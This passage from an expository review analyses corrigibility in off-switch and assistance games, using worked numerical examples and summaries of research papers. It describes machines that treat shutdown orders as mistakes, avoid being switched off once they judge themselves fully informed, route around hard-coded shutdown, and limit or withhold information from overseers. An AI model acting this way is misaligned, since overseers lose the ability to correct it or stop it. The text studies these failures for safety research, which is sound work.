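In the −10 to 90 case, p is 0.9, g is 45 and ℓ is 5, so booking without asking is worth 40. Suppose Alice accepts every hotel she would like and half of those she would dislike. Deferring to her is worth 40.25, so Rob asks. Now suppose she refuses every hotel she would dislike and 2% of those she would like. Deferring is worth 39.69, so Rob books without asking. A machine that expects its action to do good stops deferring to a slightly overcautious supervisor sooner than to a very careless one. Yet people usually want supervisors of dangerous machines to be cautious.

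### Options that a person cannot compare

Wängberg and colleagues fit human error into game theory by treating a person who errs as one who sometimes tries to minimise her own utility. Alessio Benavoli and two co-authors consider this artificial. It does not change the arithmetic when there are only two options, since any mistake means choosing the worse one. Their more serious objection is that the machine in that model never learns what the person wants.

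In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the human first sends the machine a list of comparisons, for example between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. Random noise affects her view of each recipe, so she makes mistakes most often when two are almost equally good. The machine uses the list to update its beliefs about her utilities, then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep to her usual one or let her choose. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, a machine that kept only its single best estimate of her utilities never let her choose, while machines that kept even an approximate probability distribution sometimes did.

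The paper also shows that the human has no incentive to lie about her preferences, because the machine's goal is to satisfy them. This partly answers Neth, who lists strategic lying as one source of misleading answers, but it doesn't address people who deceive themselves.

Some apparent mistakes aren't mistakes. Suppose Alice judges a hotel by comfort, on which it scores +20, and by cost, on which it scores −15, but has no fixed way of trading one against the other. If Rob makes her answer yes or no, she has to settle on weights, and they vary from day to day. If comfort gets half the weight, the hotel's total is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5 and she says yes, but if comfort gets 40%, the total is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 15 = −1 and she says no.

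*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a machine that assumes a person has a single utility function will conclude that such a person makes random errors, especially when her two considerations conflict. If the machine is also certain of her utilities, it will never defer to her, even though she is rational. The paper notes that companies usually collect preference data for language models this way, by making people pick one of two answers.

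Its remedy is to let people say that they can't compare the options. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better on every consideration. This is weaker than the original theorem, because booking the hotel may be undominated too, in which case the machine is allowed to defer but doesn't have to.

### Who pays for known errors

If the machine's prior and its model of human error are both correct, people are still at least as well off on average as they would be under whichever baseline policy the machine is compared with, because the machine could copy that policy. Human error can reduce the average benefit but can't make it negative.

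When Alice can make mistakes, Rob's policy no longer benefits every type of owner. Suppose, in the −10 to 90 case, that Alice would lose 10 from the hotel. At an error rate of 1.2%, Rob asks, and she loses 0.12 on average. At 1.3%, he books without asking, and she loses 10 for certain. The average value of Rob's policy over all types falls only from 40.01 to 40, so a designer who looked only at the average would miss the more than eighty-fold increase in this type of owner's loss.

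Repetition can make up for this. Suppose 90% of owners want coffee, and owners order the wrong drink 30% of the time. If the first order is for tea, the probability that the owner prefers tea is only 21%, so the machine makes coffee. It keeps making coffee until tea orders outnumber coffee orders by three. Tea lovers therefore get 0 on at least the first two mornings, when an obedient machine would have given them an average of 7 each morning. Eventually the machine learns what they like and gives them 10 every morning. But later learning doesn't help an owner whose papers the machine has already thrown away.

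## Wrong priors and wrong models of the person

The guarantees of average benefit assume that the machine has the right prior and the right model of human error. Suppose the company that sells the attic machine surveyed an unrepresentative group of customers. Its machine assumes that 99% of owners want their old papers gone, that 1% treasure them, and that owners answer wrongly 5% of the time. By the machine's figures, throwing the papers away at once averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, while asking first averages 0.95 × 9.9 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 9.38, so it throws them away without asking.

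If 20% of owners actually treasure their papers, throwing them away averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, which is worse than having no machine. Asking would have averaged 7.1.

| True split | Machine believes 99/1 and doesn't ask | Machine believes 80/20 and asks |
|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | 9.4 | 9.38 |
| 90/10 | 4 | 8.3 |
| 80/20 | −2 | 7.1 |

Here, overestimating the share of owners who treasure their papers does much less harm than underestimating it. If the machine believes the share is 20% when it is actually 1%, owners lose 0.02 on average, compared with 9.1 if it makes the opposite mistake.

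An owner might see the machine heading for the attic and say no. For the machine with the 99/1 prior, this raises the probability that she treasures her papers from 1% to 16%. The machine carries on, because leaving the papers alone looks better only once that probability reaches 1/6, or about 16.7%. A second, independent no would raise it to 78% and stop the machine, so more evidence can correct its mistake. But if its prior had given no probability to owners who treasure their papers, it would treat every no as a slip. This error is called misspecification, and the machine could not correct it because it could not represent the possibility that she treasures them.

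A wrong model of human error can also stop the machine from asking. If the machine has the correct 90/10 prior but believes that owners err 40% of the time, it throws the papers away and averages 4. If owners really err 5% of the time, asking would have averaged 8.3.

### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how one programming mistake can make a machine that learns preferences ignore people. The machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The human's preference type θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The machine then believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, or either 2 or 54.

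The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In half of these cases θ is 1, so the human loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The human gains at most 2 in the other cases, so the average is negative whatever the human does. With the best possible recommendations, the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05. A machine that could not have the fault would average 1.5.

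Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the machine has started on the risky action but before the payoff. This doesn't help, because the faulty machine also prefers 2 or 54 to 0. The human can get a positive average only if the programmers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown orders. She can then always recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine starts on the risky one. This earns 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. If she does this only when θ is 1, and recommends the risky action when θ is 0, she averages 1.45. The hard-coded rule fails if the machine can find a course of action in which the order never reaches it.

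The off-switch theorem and the theorem that a learning machine does at least as well as an obedient one both assume that the machine's beliefs about the human's utility are correct, given its evidence. Carey's faulty machine has the right prior over θ and is unsure which value is true, but it doesn't consider the utility function that a human with θ = 1 actually has. In its model, both types of human prefer the risky action, so it treats a recommendation of the safe one as a mistake that gives no evidence about θ. Its uncertainty doesn't make it defer, because all the utility functions it considers favour the same action.

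Carey's machine assumes that people choose at random less than 1% of the time. If it had also given a 10% probability to its own sign being wrong, a single recommendation of the safe action would have raised the probability that the risky action was worth −50 from 5% to more than 91%, and the machine would have complied. But the designers would have had to foresee that mistake and every other one that mattered. Carey argues that reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, so real machines will rely on approximations, which would also have to be free of serious errors. He adds that a wrong prior can produce the same failure and a wrong discount rate can cause similar ones.

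### Missing features and extra ones

In some simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues gave the machine a model with the wrong features. The machine estimates how much weight the human gives each feature by maximum likelihood, picking the weights that would make her orders most probable.

If the machine's model lacks some of the features the human cares about, its autonomy advantage can be negative, meaning she would have done better with a machine that obeyed every order. If the model contains extra features that she doesn't care about, the machine still outperforms the obedient one and eventually does as well as possible, because it learns to ignore them. Compared with a machine that has the correct model, one with extra features is more obedient and one with missing features is less obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards a more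 complex model.

The machine that makes morning drinks can do worse than an obedient one if its model leaves out something that affects what its owner wants. Suppose she wants tea after a bad night, which happens on 30% of mornings, and coffee otherwise, and always orders the drink she wants. The machine's model leaves out sleep and assumes that each owner has one favourite drink and sometimes orders the other by mistake. The machine infers that she likes coffee and makes it every day, so she gets the right drink on 70% of mornings and the machine averages 7. An obedient machine would average 10. But an owner who always wants coffee and orders tea by mistake on 30% of mornings would produce the same record of orders, and for her the learning machine would average 10 and the obedient one 7.

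Milli and colleagues also studied a machine that is wrong about β, the randomness of the human's choices. The maximum-likelihood machine takes the same actions as it would with the correct β. If it believes she is twice as random as she is, it doubles all its estimated weights to account for the same orders, and doubling every weight doesn't change which action is best. If a machine combines her orders with a prior, a wrong β can change its actions, because β determines how far the orders can outweigh the prior. This is why the attic machine that overestimated the error rate went wrong.

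Milli and colleagues propose detecting missing features through a trial period in which the machine obeys every order and checks whether each one, taken alone, would be the best action under some set of weights. Suppose three hotels score −1, 0 and 1 for comfort, and the same for quiet. Alice picks the middle one because it is near her mother's flat. No weights on comfort and quiet make the middle hotel the best, so her choice suggests that the machine's model is missing a feature. If too many orders fail the check, the machine keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

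The check would not have caught the problem with the morning drinks, because some owners do prefer tea and others coffee, so each order makes sense on its own. Carey describes another fault that a trial period can miss, in which the machine can't tell two actions apart. For example, a machine might record regular and decaffeinated coffee as the same drink. If its owner orders decaffeinated every morning of the trial, the machine predicts "coffee" correctly every time, but afterwards it always makes regular.

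### Learning preferences and mistakes together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a machine can't infer both what people want and how they go wrong from their behaviour alone. Designers who can't write down a correct model of human error therefore can't rely on the machine to learn one just by watching people. The paper describes a person as a reward function together with a planner, which contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, which is all the machine sees.

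Suppose Alice says no whenever a machine offers to clear her attic. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that fit any behaviour, including hers:

| How Alice chooses | What Alice values | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Leaving the papers |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Throwing them away |
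| Ignores rewards | 0 for everything | Makes no difference |

All three hypotheses predict everything Alice does in every situation. Bayesian updating therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same number each time, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior, however long the machine watches her. If the machine knows nothing about the planner, then for any policy it follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

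When explanations fit equally well, the usual rule is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour, and the three in the table contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest. A realistic explanation needs more information. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to state how much of each price came from preference and how much from the number.

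Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic explanation from its opposite. If Alice's behavior can be explained by assuming that she tries to get what she wants and usually succeeds, it can also be explained by assuming that she wants the opposite and usually fails. Written as a program, the second explanation is the first with two signs flipped, so it is barely longer. This part of the argument assumes only that flipping a sign takes little code in the chosen programming language. The claim that realistic explanations are longer than the three in the table is less certain, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture.

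People can recognise each other's mistakes, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and suggest building such "normative assumptions" into machines. Assuming that people tend to choose what they want would exclude the second and third explanations in the table, but not the first, on which Alice never makes a mistake. To exclude that too, a designer could assume that people care about outcomes and not about merely having acted in a certain way. The problem is therefore solvable, but only with assumptions that behaviour can't confirm.

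A machine could also learn about people's mistakes from tasks where it already knows what they want, such as games that pay players for each point. But it would have to assume that people make the same mistakes in other tasks. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a 2019 attempt to learn people's behaviour and their rewards in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

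The argument also applies to asking people what they want, since answering is a kind of behaviour. Asking twice, as in the attic example, reduces the harm from slips only if the slips are independent, which the designer has to assume. It doesn't correct systematic errors. An owner who orders tea because she wrongly believes that coffee is bad for her heart will confirm the order every time.

### How wrong the model can be

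No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. A slightly wrong prior does limited harm. If the choice of policy can't change any type's expected utility by more than B, then a prior that assigns a share δ of the probability to the wrong types lowers expected utility by at most 2Bδ on average. In the attic example, B is 50 and δ is 0.19, so the limit is 19, and the actual loss was 9.1. But an error in the model of behaviour affects how the machine interprets every observation, so more evidence can make it more confident of something false.

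Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard models of behaviour can tolerate, given unlimited data. A machine that assumes people are perfectly rational tolerates none, but one that assumes they are noisily rational will identify the best policy as long as people have some chance of taking every action and, in every situation, take the best actions most often. Their mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The machine with the morning drinks went wrong because its model treated mornings after good and bad nights as the same situation.

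Sometimes the machine also needs to rank the policies that aren't best, for example because the best one is unavailable. In that case, the only error the noisily rational model is robust to is a wrong value of β. This agrees with what Milli and colleagues found for maximum likelihood.

None of the standard models is robust to an error in the discount rate. Suppose Alice values tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's. Gaining 900 today and losing 1,000 tomorrow is then worth 0 to her, so she makes the same choices whether or not her reward function contains such pairs. A machine that assumes 91% would value each pair at −10. The amounts in a pair can be arbitrarily large, so an error of one percentage point can outweigh everything else she cares about.

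*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an almost correct discount rate does not guarantee that the inferred preferences will be almost correct, as Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance between the true and inferred reward functions can be about 0.5 or more. An error in the machine's model of how actions affect the world can have the same effect. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so at least an error in the discount rate is likely.

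Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in observing a person's behaviour can lead to nearly the opposite ranking. That may not matter much if Alice is almost indifferent between tea and coffee, since she loses little when the machine gets her preference backwards. It could matter more for options that people hardly ever choose. If Alice is noisily rational with β = 10, she picks an option worth 138 less than the best about once for every million times she picks the best, and an option worth 207 less about once for every billion. A machine would therefore have to watch an enormous number of choices to learn which of the two was worse.

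These worst-case results show that some reward functions lead to large errors, but not that typical human preferences do. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, making the model more accurate reduced the error in the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the reward functions the machine considers might exclude the bad cases, provided that the true one stays in. But Russell wants a prior that gives some probability to every logically possible preference. Restricting the hypotheses risks leaving out the true one, while a broader set contains more hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

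### A machine with nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a more general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. An article on the forum LessWrong, *updated deference*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A machine is unsure which of several utility functions is the right one, but believes that people act on the right one.
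2. When people reach for the off switch, letting them use it is better than acting on the machine's current best guess.
3. It is better still to stay on, learn which utility function is right, and then maximise it, if the machine would be more effective at this than people are.
4. Once the machine has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.
5. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

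For example, suppose three goals are equally likely to be the right one, and achieving the right one is worth 9 while achieving either of the others is worth 0. A machine that guesses achieves 3 on average. If people switch the machine off and pursue the goal themselves, they might achieve 5. But if the machine stays on and finds out which goal is right, it achieves 9, minus any value lost in finding out.

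The original off-switch game ends after one decision, so it cannot include the third step. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds. If the human responds to the first proposal with "shut down", the machine does best to stay on, do nothing for the rest of the round and propose something else in the next. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this version of the game, because she would then say "shut down" only if no other proposal was worth hearing.

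*updated deference* argues that if a designer tried to keep a machine deferential by making it believe that it can't learn which utility function is right, this would remove the machine's reason for deferring. If people's actions serve the right utility function better than the others, the machine can learn which one it is by watching them. If their actions reveal nothing because those actions do fairly well under every candidate, a more capable machine could probably do better under all of them.

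One reply is that a machine that has learned everything relevant should know what people want. If so, it will switch itself off whenever that is best for them, and refuse to be switched off only when refusing leaves them better off. The paper *updated deference* accepts this much. It says that if anyone could specify a prior that reliably led to the right values, making a superintelligent machine safe would reduce to building a machine with that prior.

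Russell made three further points in an exchange with Yudkowsky that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The article's example is a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. Russell replied that a machine could reach this state only if its prior had ruled out everything else people might want. He added that even if the prior excluded the true utility function, it might include one so close that maximising it gave people 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve alone. He also argued that staying on to observe is an action, so the machine should ask permission unless it is certain that observing is harmless.

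Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops gathering evidence when more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises the average of the utility functions it still considers possible, just as a fixed-objective machine maximises its objective. He expects this average to be very far from what people value under any learning rule that anyone can now write down. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that people can't correct.

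Such a machine is possible in principle, and the one that makes morning drinks is a small example. After a few hundred mornings, the machine is almost certain that its owner wants coffee every day. Suppose making her own drinks would be worth 8 a morning to her, after allowing for the trouble. The machine provides 7, so she is right to want it switched off. But the machine believes that it provides 10 and that switching it off would leave her 2 a morning worse off. It already expects her to make mistakes, so it treats her order to shut down as another one. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints online material published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns of a machine that predicts where its learning rule will end up and then ignores "the frantically waving humans" who say the rule is wrong.

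Russell's figure of 99.9% doesn't show that a nearly correct utility function is safe, because it measures how much people benefit, not how closely the machine's utility function resembles theirs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that leaving a single attribute out of a utility function can lead to unlimited losses. A machine might therefore get 99% of what people value right and still leave them far worse off.

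The objection therefore shows that if the machine's prior or its model of people is wrong enough, value uncertainty gives people no dependable way to correct the machine. It doesn't refute the theorems about benefit, which assume that both are correct. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* similarly argues that irrational people are not a serious problem if the machine knows exactly how they are irrational, and that the trouble comes from misspecification. A reply in the same discussion suggests that machines should stay uncertain between several models of human behaviour, since no single one will be right.

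That helps only if the machine can observe something that the models predict differently. Suppose the drinks machine assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that its owner's orders for tea are sincere. If bad nights come at random and the machine can't detect them, both hypotheses predict tea on 30% of mornings, so the probability stays at 5% however long the machine observes her. If it can detect them, and over ten mornings she orders tea after each of three bad nights and coffee on the other seven days, the probability rises to 96%.

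## What the person must know

In the off-switch game, Alice knows exactly what the hotel is worth to her. A real traveller might not know that there is a building site next door, or whether she enjoys spa hotels. A machine that learns from her behaviour may also misjudge what she wants unless she knows how it interprets what she does.

### Seeing less than the machine

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the game in which the human and the machine have different information. Chance picks a state of the world, and each player makes an observation that depends on it. The machine then acts, switches itself off or defers, as before. The players share a payoff that depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. The human is rational, deferring carries no penalty, and both players know the rules and the probabilities.

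In the simplest example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has code that works on just one of the versions, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
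|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always defers, the user learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she lets it run. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The players do better if the machine runs code for version 1.0 without asking and defers to the user only when it has code for version 2.0. The user still stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best pair of policies, so a machine that shares the user's goal will sometimes act without asking her even though she is perfectly rational.

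The user is still better off with the machine. Owners of version 1.0 gain 1.5 on average compared with a machine that always defers, and owners of version 2.0 get the same from either machine. But the off-switch theorem's other conclusion, that the machine has no reason to bypass a rational human, fails here because it requires the human to know everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine's observation adds nothing to the human's, always deferring is one of the best policies, even if neither of them knows the full state. They also prove that the machine never needs to defer if the human's observation adds nothing to its own.

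A second example shows that a better-informed human does not always get more deference. In it, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| Value of running the code | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine does best to defer every time. She allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average is 1. If she can see the whole number, the machine does best to run type A without asking and defer only on type B, which she stops on version 1.0. This raises the average to 8/6, or about 1.33. If the machine still deferred every time, her extra knowledge would raise the average only to 7/6, because she can identify the one disastrous case only when a question always means that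 the code is type B.

Garber and colleagues use an existing theorem about games with shared payoffs to show that giving either player more information never lowers the payoff of the best joint policy. But the added information can make the machine defer either more or less, and taking information away from the machine can also make it defer less.

Communication between the players helps if they can say enough. A machine that can report its whole observation without penalty can always defer without any loss. In the first example, it would report which version the code is for, the user would avoid both bad combinations, and the average would be 2. But a channel that carries only a few possible messages can make the machine defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message changes the best machine from one that always defers to one that hardly ever does. Nayebi avoids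 these reversals by ranking deference above usefulness, so that the machine waits regardless of what each side knows. In the first example, if the machine can't describe the code, waiting every time loses the user 0.75 on average.

### Knowing what a question means

Deferring can fail to protect a person who doesn't realise that a question is a warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator can't see this from the floor. To her, the grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

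If she infers nothing from the robot's question, she will tell it to go ahead. Asking costs 100, so a robot that foresees this answer goes ahead without asking and brings down the stack. If they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage, the question raises her probability of damage from 30% to 100%, and she stops the robot. An operator whose initial probability was above 430/1,270, or about 34%, would stop it even if she inferred nothing from the question.

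The example depends partly on the robot's limited options. It can go ahead or ask, but it can't refuse the job, whereas the machine in the off-switch game could refuse by switching itself off. The robot puts the chance that the operator wouldn't mind the damage at 50%. Refusing would still be better than going ahead unless an operator who didn't mind the damage gained more than 840 from the grab.

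Repetition also helps. Tong shows that an operator can learn from accidents, since a grab from a damaged shelf topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time. The robot could instead ask even though she will ignore the question this time, provided she takes it into account from the next round on. Asking loses 100 now but prevents later accidents.

Garber and colleagues prove that giving better information to a person who ignores what a question implies can lower the payoff, because she may use it to overrule the machine when the machine's judgment was better. A machine that shared her goals could then have a reason to keep information from her.

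In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) find that in longer games, an assistant with exactly the human's goals may still do best by limiting what the human observes. It may know something it can't tell her directly, so it hides the options it knows won't work. It may alter a choice to learn her preferences, because the altered choice may reveal more about them than the real one. Or she may make fewer mistakes with a short summary than with the full details, even if neither player knows anything the other doesn't.

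The assistant doesn't need to hide options if it can tell the person what it knows, and it doesn't need to alter choices if she can also tell it what she wants. But Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time and people may misunderstand them. A person who knows the assistant's policy can also work out what it was trying to convey. If she knows that it removes only options that won't work, she learns more from a shortened list than she would from the full one. But someone who doesn't know the policy can't distinguish this assistant from one that hides things for its own purposes. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants disclose when they are limiting information and let users override them.

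### Not yet knowing what one likes

In an assistance game, the human knows her preference type from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards she doesn't know. She learns about each option only by trying it. Her regret is the total reward she loses compared with choosing the best option every time.

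In the assistive version, the human asks for an option in each round, and the machine gives her that option or a different one. She then finds out how much she likes it, which is the reward. The machine never sees the reward, so it has to learn her tastes from her requests while she is still learning them herself.

If a person already knows her tastes and asks for her favourite more often than for any other option, the machine can give her whatever she has requested most often, and its total expected regret stays finite however many rounds there are. A person who doesn't yet know her tastes has to keep checking options that might turn out to be better, so even with the best strategy, her expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

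The machine can still help under a fairly weak condition, which is that the human asks most often for whichever option has given her the best average so far, counting the rounds in which the machine chose for her. Chan and colleagues prove that a machine can then bring the average regret per round down towards zero. It gives her every option again and again, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise gives her what she has requested most often. She gets experience she might not have sought, and the machine corrects her occasional slips.

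A machine that wrongly assumes its owner knows her own tastes can keep her from discovering them. Suppose the owner of a drinks machine knows that coffee is worth 6 to her every morning. She has never tried tea, which is worth 10 to her on 80% of mornings and 0 on the rest, an average of 8. She orders tea on the first day and after that orders the drink with the better average so far. There is a one in five chance that her first cup of tea is bad and she goes back to coffee. The machine makes whatever she has ordered most often, with ties going to the latest order, so she then drinks coffee forever and gets 2 less a morning, on average, than she would from tea. If the machine had made her tea now and then, two good cups would have raised tea's average to 6.7 and she would have started ordering it again.

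This owner would have been stuck without the machine too. Suppose instead that she orders the other drink one morning in ten. Left alone, she would eventually discover that she prefers tea and then average 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8. But once coffee is well ahead, the machine treats her orders for tea as slips and makes coffee, so she doesn't get to try tea and her average stays at 6.

Chan and colleagues found the same kind of harm in simulations with four options over 50 rounds, where each option paid 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. They trained one machine for each way of learning and another for a person who already knows her tastes. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

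| How the simulated person chooses | Machine with the correct model | Machine that assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option so far, with occasional random trials | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
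| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Machines that ignored people's learning did worse than no assistance in every case but one. A machine with the correct model could give the person whatever she asks for, so the loss of 0.71 in the last row arose solely because the training found policies that were only approximately optimal.

The machine's help produced the largest gain for a person following a simple rule that performs poorly on its own. She repeats a choice after every success and switches after every failure, so she abandons even the best option whenever it fails. But the machine can infer from her next request exactly how the last round went. Chan and colleagues prove that it can therefore do as well as if it observed the rewards directly. In the simulations, the person and machine together had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

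How much a machine can help depends on how much people's choices reveal. If N options are equally likely to be the best, a machine can pick the best one with probability at least 1 − f only if the person's requests carry at least (1 − f) × log₂N − 1 bits of information about which one it is. To be right three times out of four among 16 options, the machine needs at least 0.75 × 4 − 1 = 2 bits.

These were simulated strategies, and nobody knows which of them real people resemble. A machine with the wrong model of learning often did harm as well, though the one trained for the person in the first row helped all four weaker learners. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a broader range of learners, watched by a machine that doesn't intervene. They assume only that the learner's average regret goes to zero over time or that she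 eventually becomes noisily rational. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

### Knowing how the machine reads behaviour

A person can understand the situation and know what she wants, yet still fail to convey it to the machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with building blocks. A person and a robot have stacked one block on another, and each will add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The person places her block first.

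The robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would then always put her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape needs a block in each place and doesn't care which comes first, so she puts hers at the side half the time. Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants the wide shape. If she puts her block at the side, Bayesian updating gives:

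P(wide | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest the robot's probability can go after one action, because everything the person could usefully do for the wide shape is also a sensible start on the tall one. Making her more rational wouldn't raise this limit, because the formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake.

The robot puts its block at the side only if the wide shape is more likely than not, and 2b/(1 + b) is below 1/2 whenever b is below 1/3. Suppose b is 0.2 and she wants the wide shape. The robot will build the tall shape whatever she does. If she puts her block at the side, the probability of the wide shape rises only to 1/3, so the robot completes the tall shape by putting its block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot concludes that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side.

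The robot's prior may be perfectly accurate here. If 20% of people want the wide shape, the robot serves the other 80% as well as possible and averages 1.6 out of a possible 2. The 20% get 0 and cannot correct the robot.

### Acting to inform

The cap disappears if the person chooses her action to inform the robot and the robot expects this. In the office example, the human did something similar by making one paperclip and one staple to steer the machine towards a mixed batch. Here, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work out the person's choice by having her imagine a robot that sometimes makes mistakes and assumes she acts as if she were alone.

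Let b be 0.2 again, and suppose the imagined robot is noisily rational with β = 1. If she puts her block at the side, this robot puts its own at the side 34% of the time and on top 66% of the time. If she puts hers on top, it puts its own on top 88% of the time. Someone who wants the tall shape then expects 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 from starting at the side and 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 from starting on top, so she now prefers the top, where before she was indifferent. Someone who wants the wide shape expects 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top, so she still chooses the side.

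The two kinds of people now act differently. A robot that expects them to reason this way can be certain after one block which shape the person wants, whatever its prior was, and completes the right shape every time. The argument depends on the imagined robot making mistakes. If it never made any, someone who wanted the tall shape would get 2 from either start, and the tie would return.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces the best possible joint play under certain conditions. When people act to inform the robot, each action must be a best choice for at most one goal. The person's informative action must also still allow the result that she and the robot could have achieved if the robot had known her goal from the start. Both must choose without error and know the robot's prior.

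The requirement that people choose without error matters. The person in the example might be noisily rational, with a lower β meaning fewer mistakes. If her β is 0.1, a block at the side raises the robot's probability of the wide shape from 20% to about 95%. If her β is 1, the block raises it only to 31%, and the robot still builds the tall shape.

### People who don't act to inform

A robot that expects informative behaviour may meet someone who is just getting on with the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the possible pairings. A literal person acts as if alone, and a literal robot assumes that she does. An informative person chooses actions that will teach a literal robot, and a pragmatic robot assumes that she does. With b = 0.2, the block example gives these payoffs:

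| | Wants the wide shape (20%) | Wants the tall shape (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative person, pragmatic robot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Informative person, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal person, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal person, pragmatic robot | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

In the last row, half of the people who want the tall shape happen to start at the side. The robot takes this as a sign that they want the wide shape and puts the next block in the wrong place.

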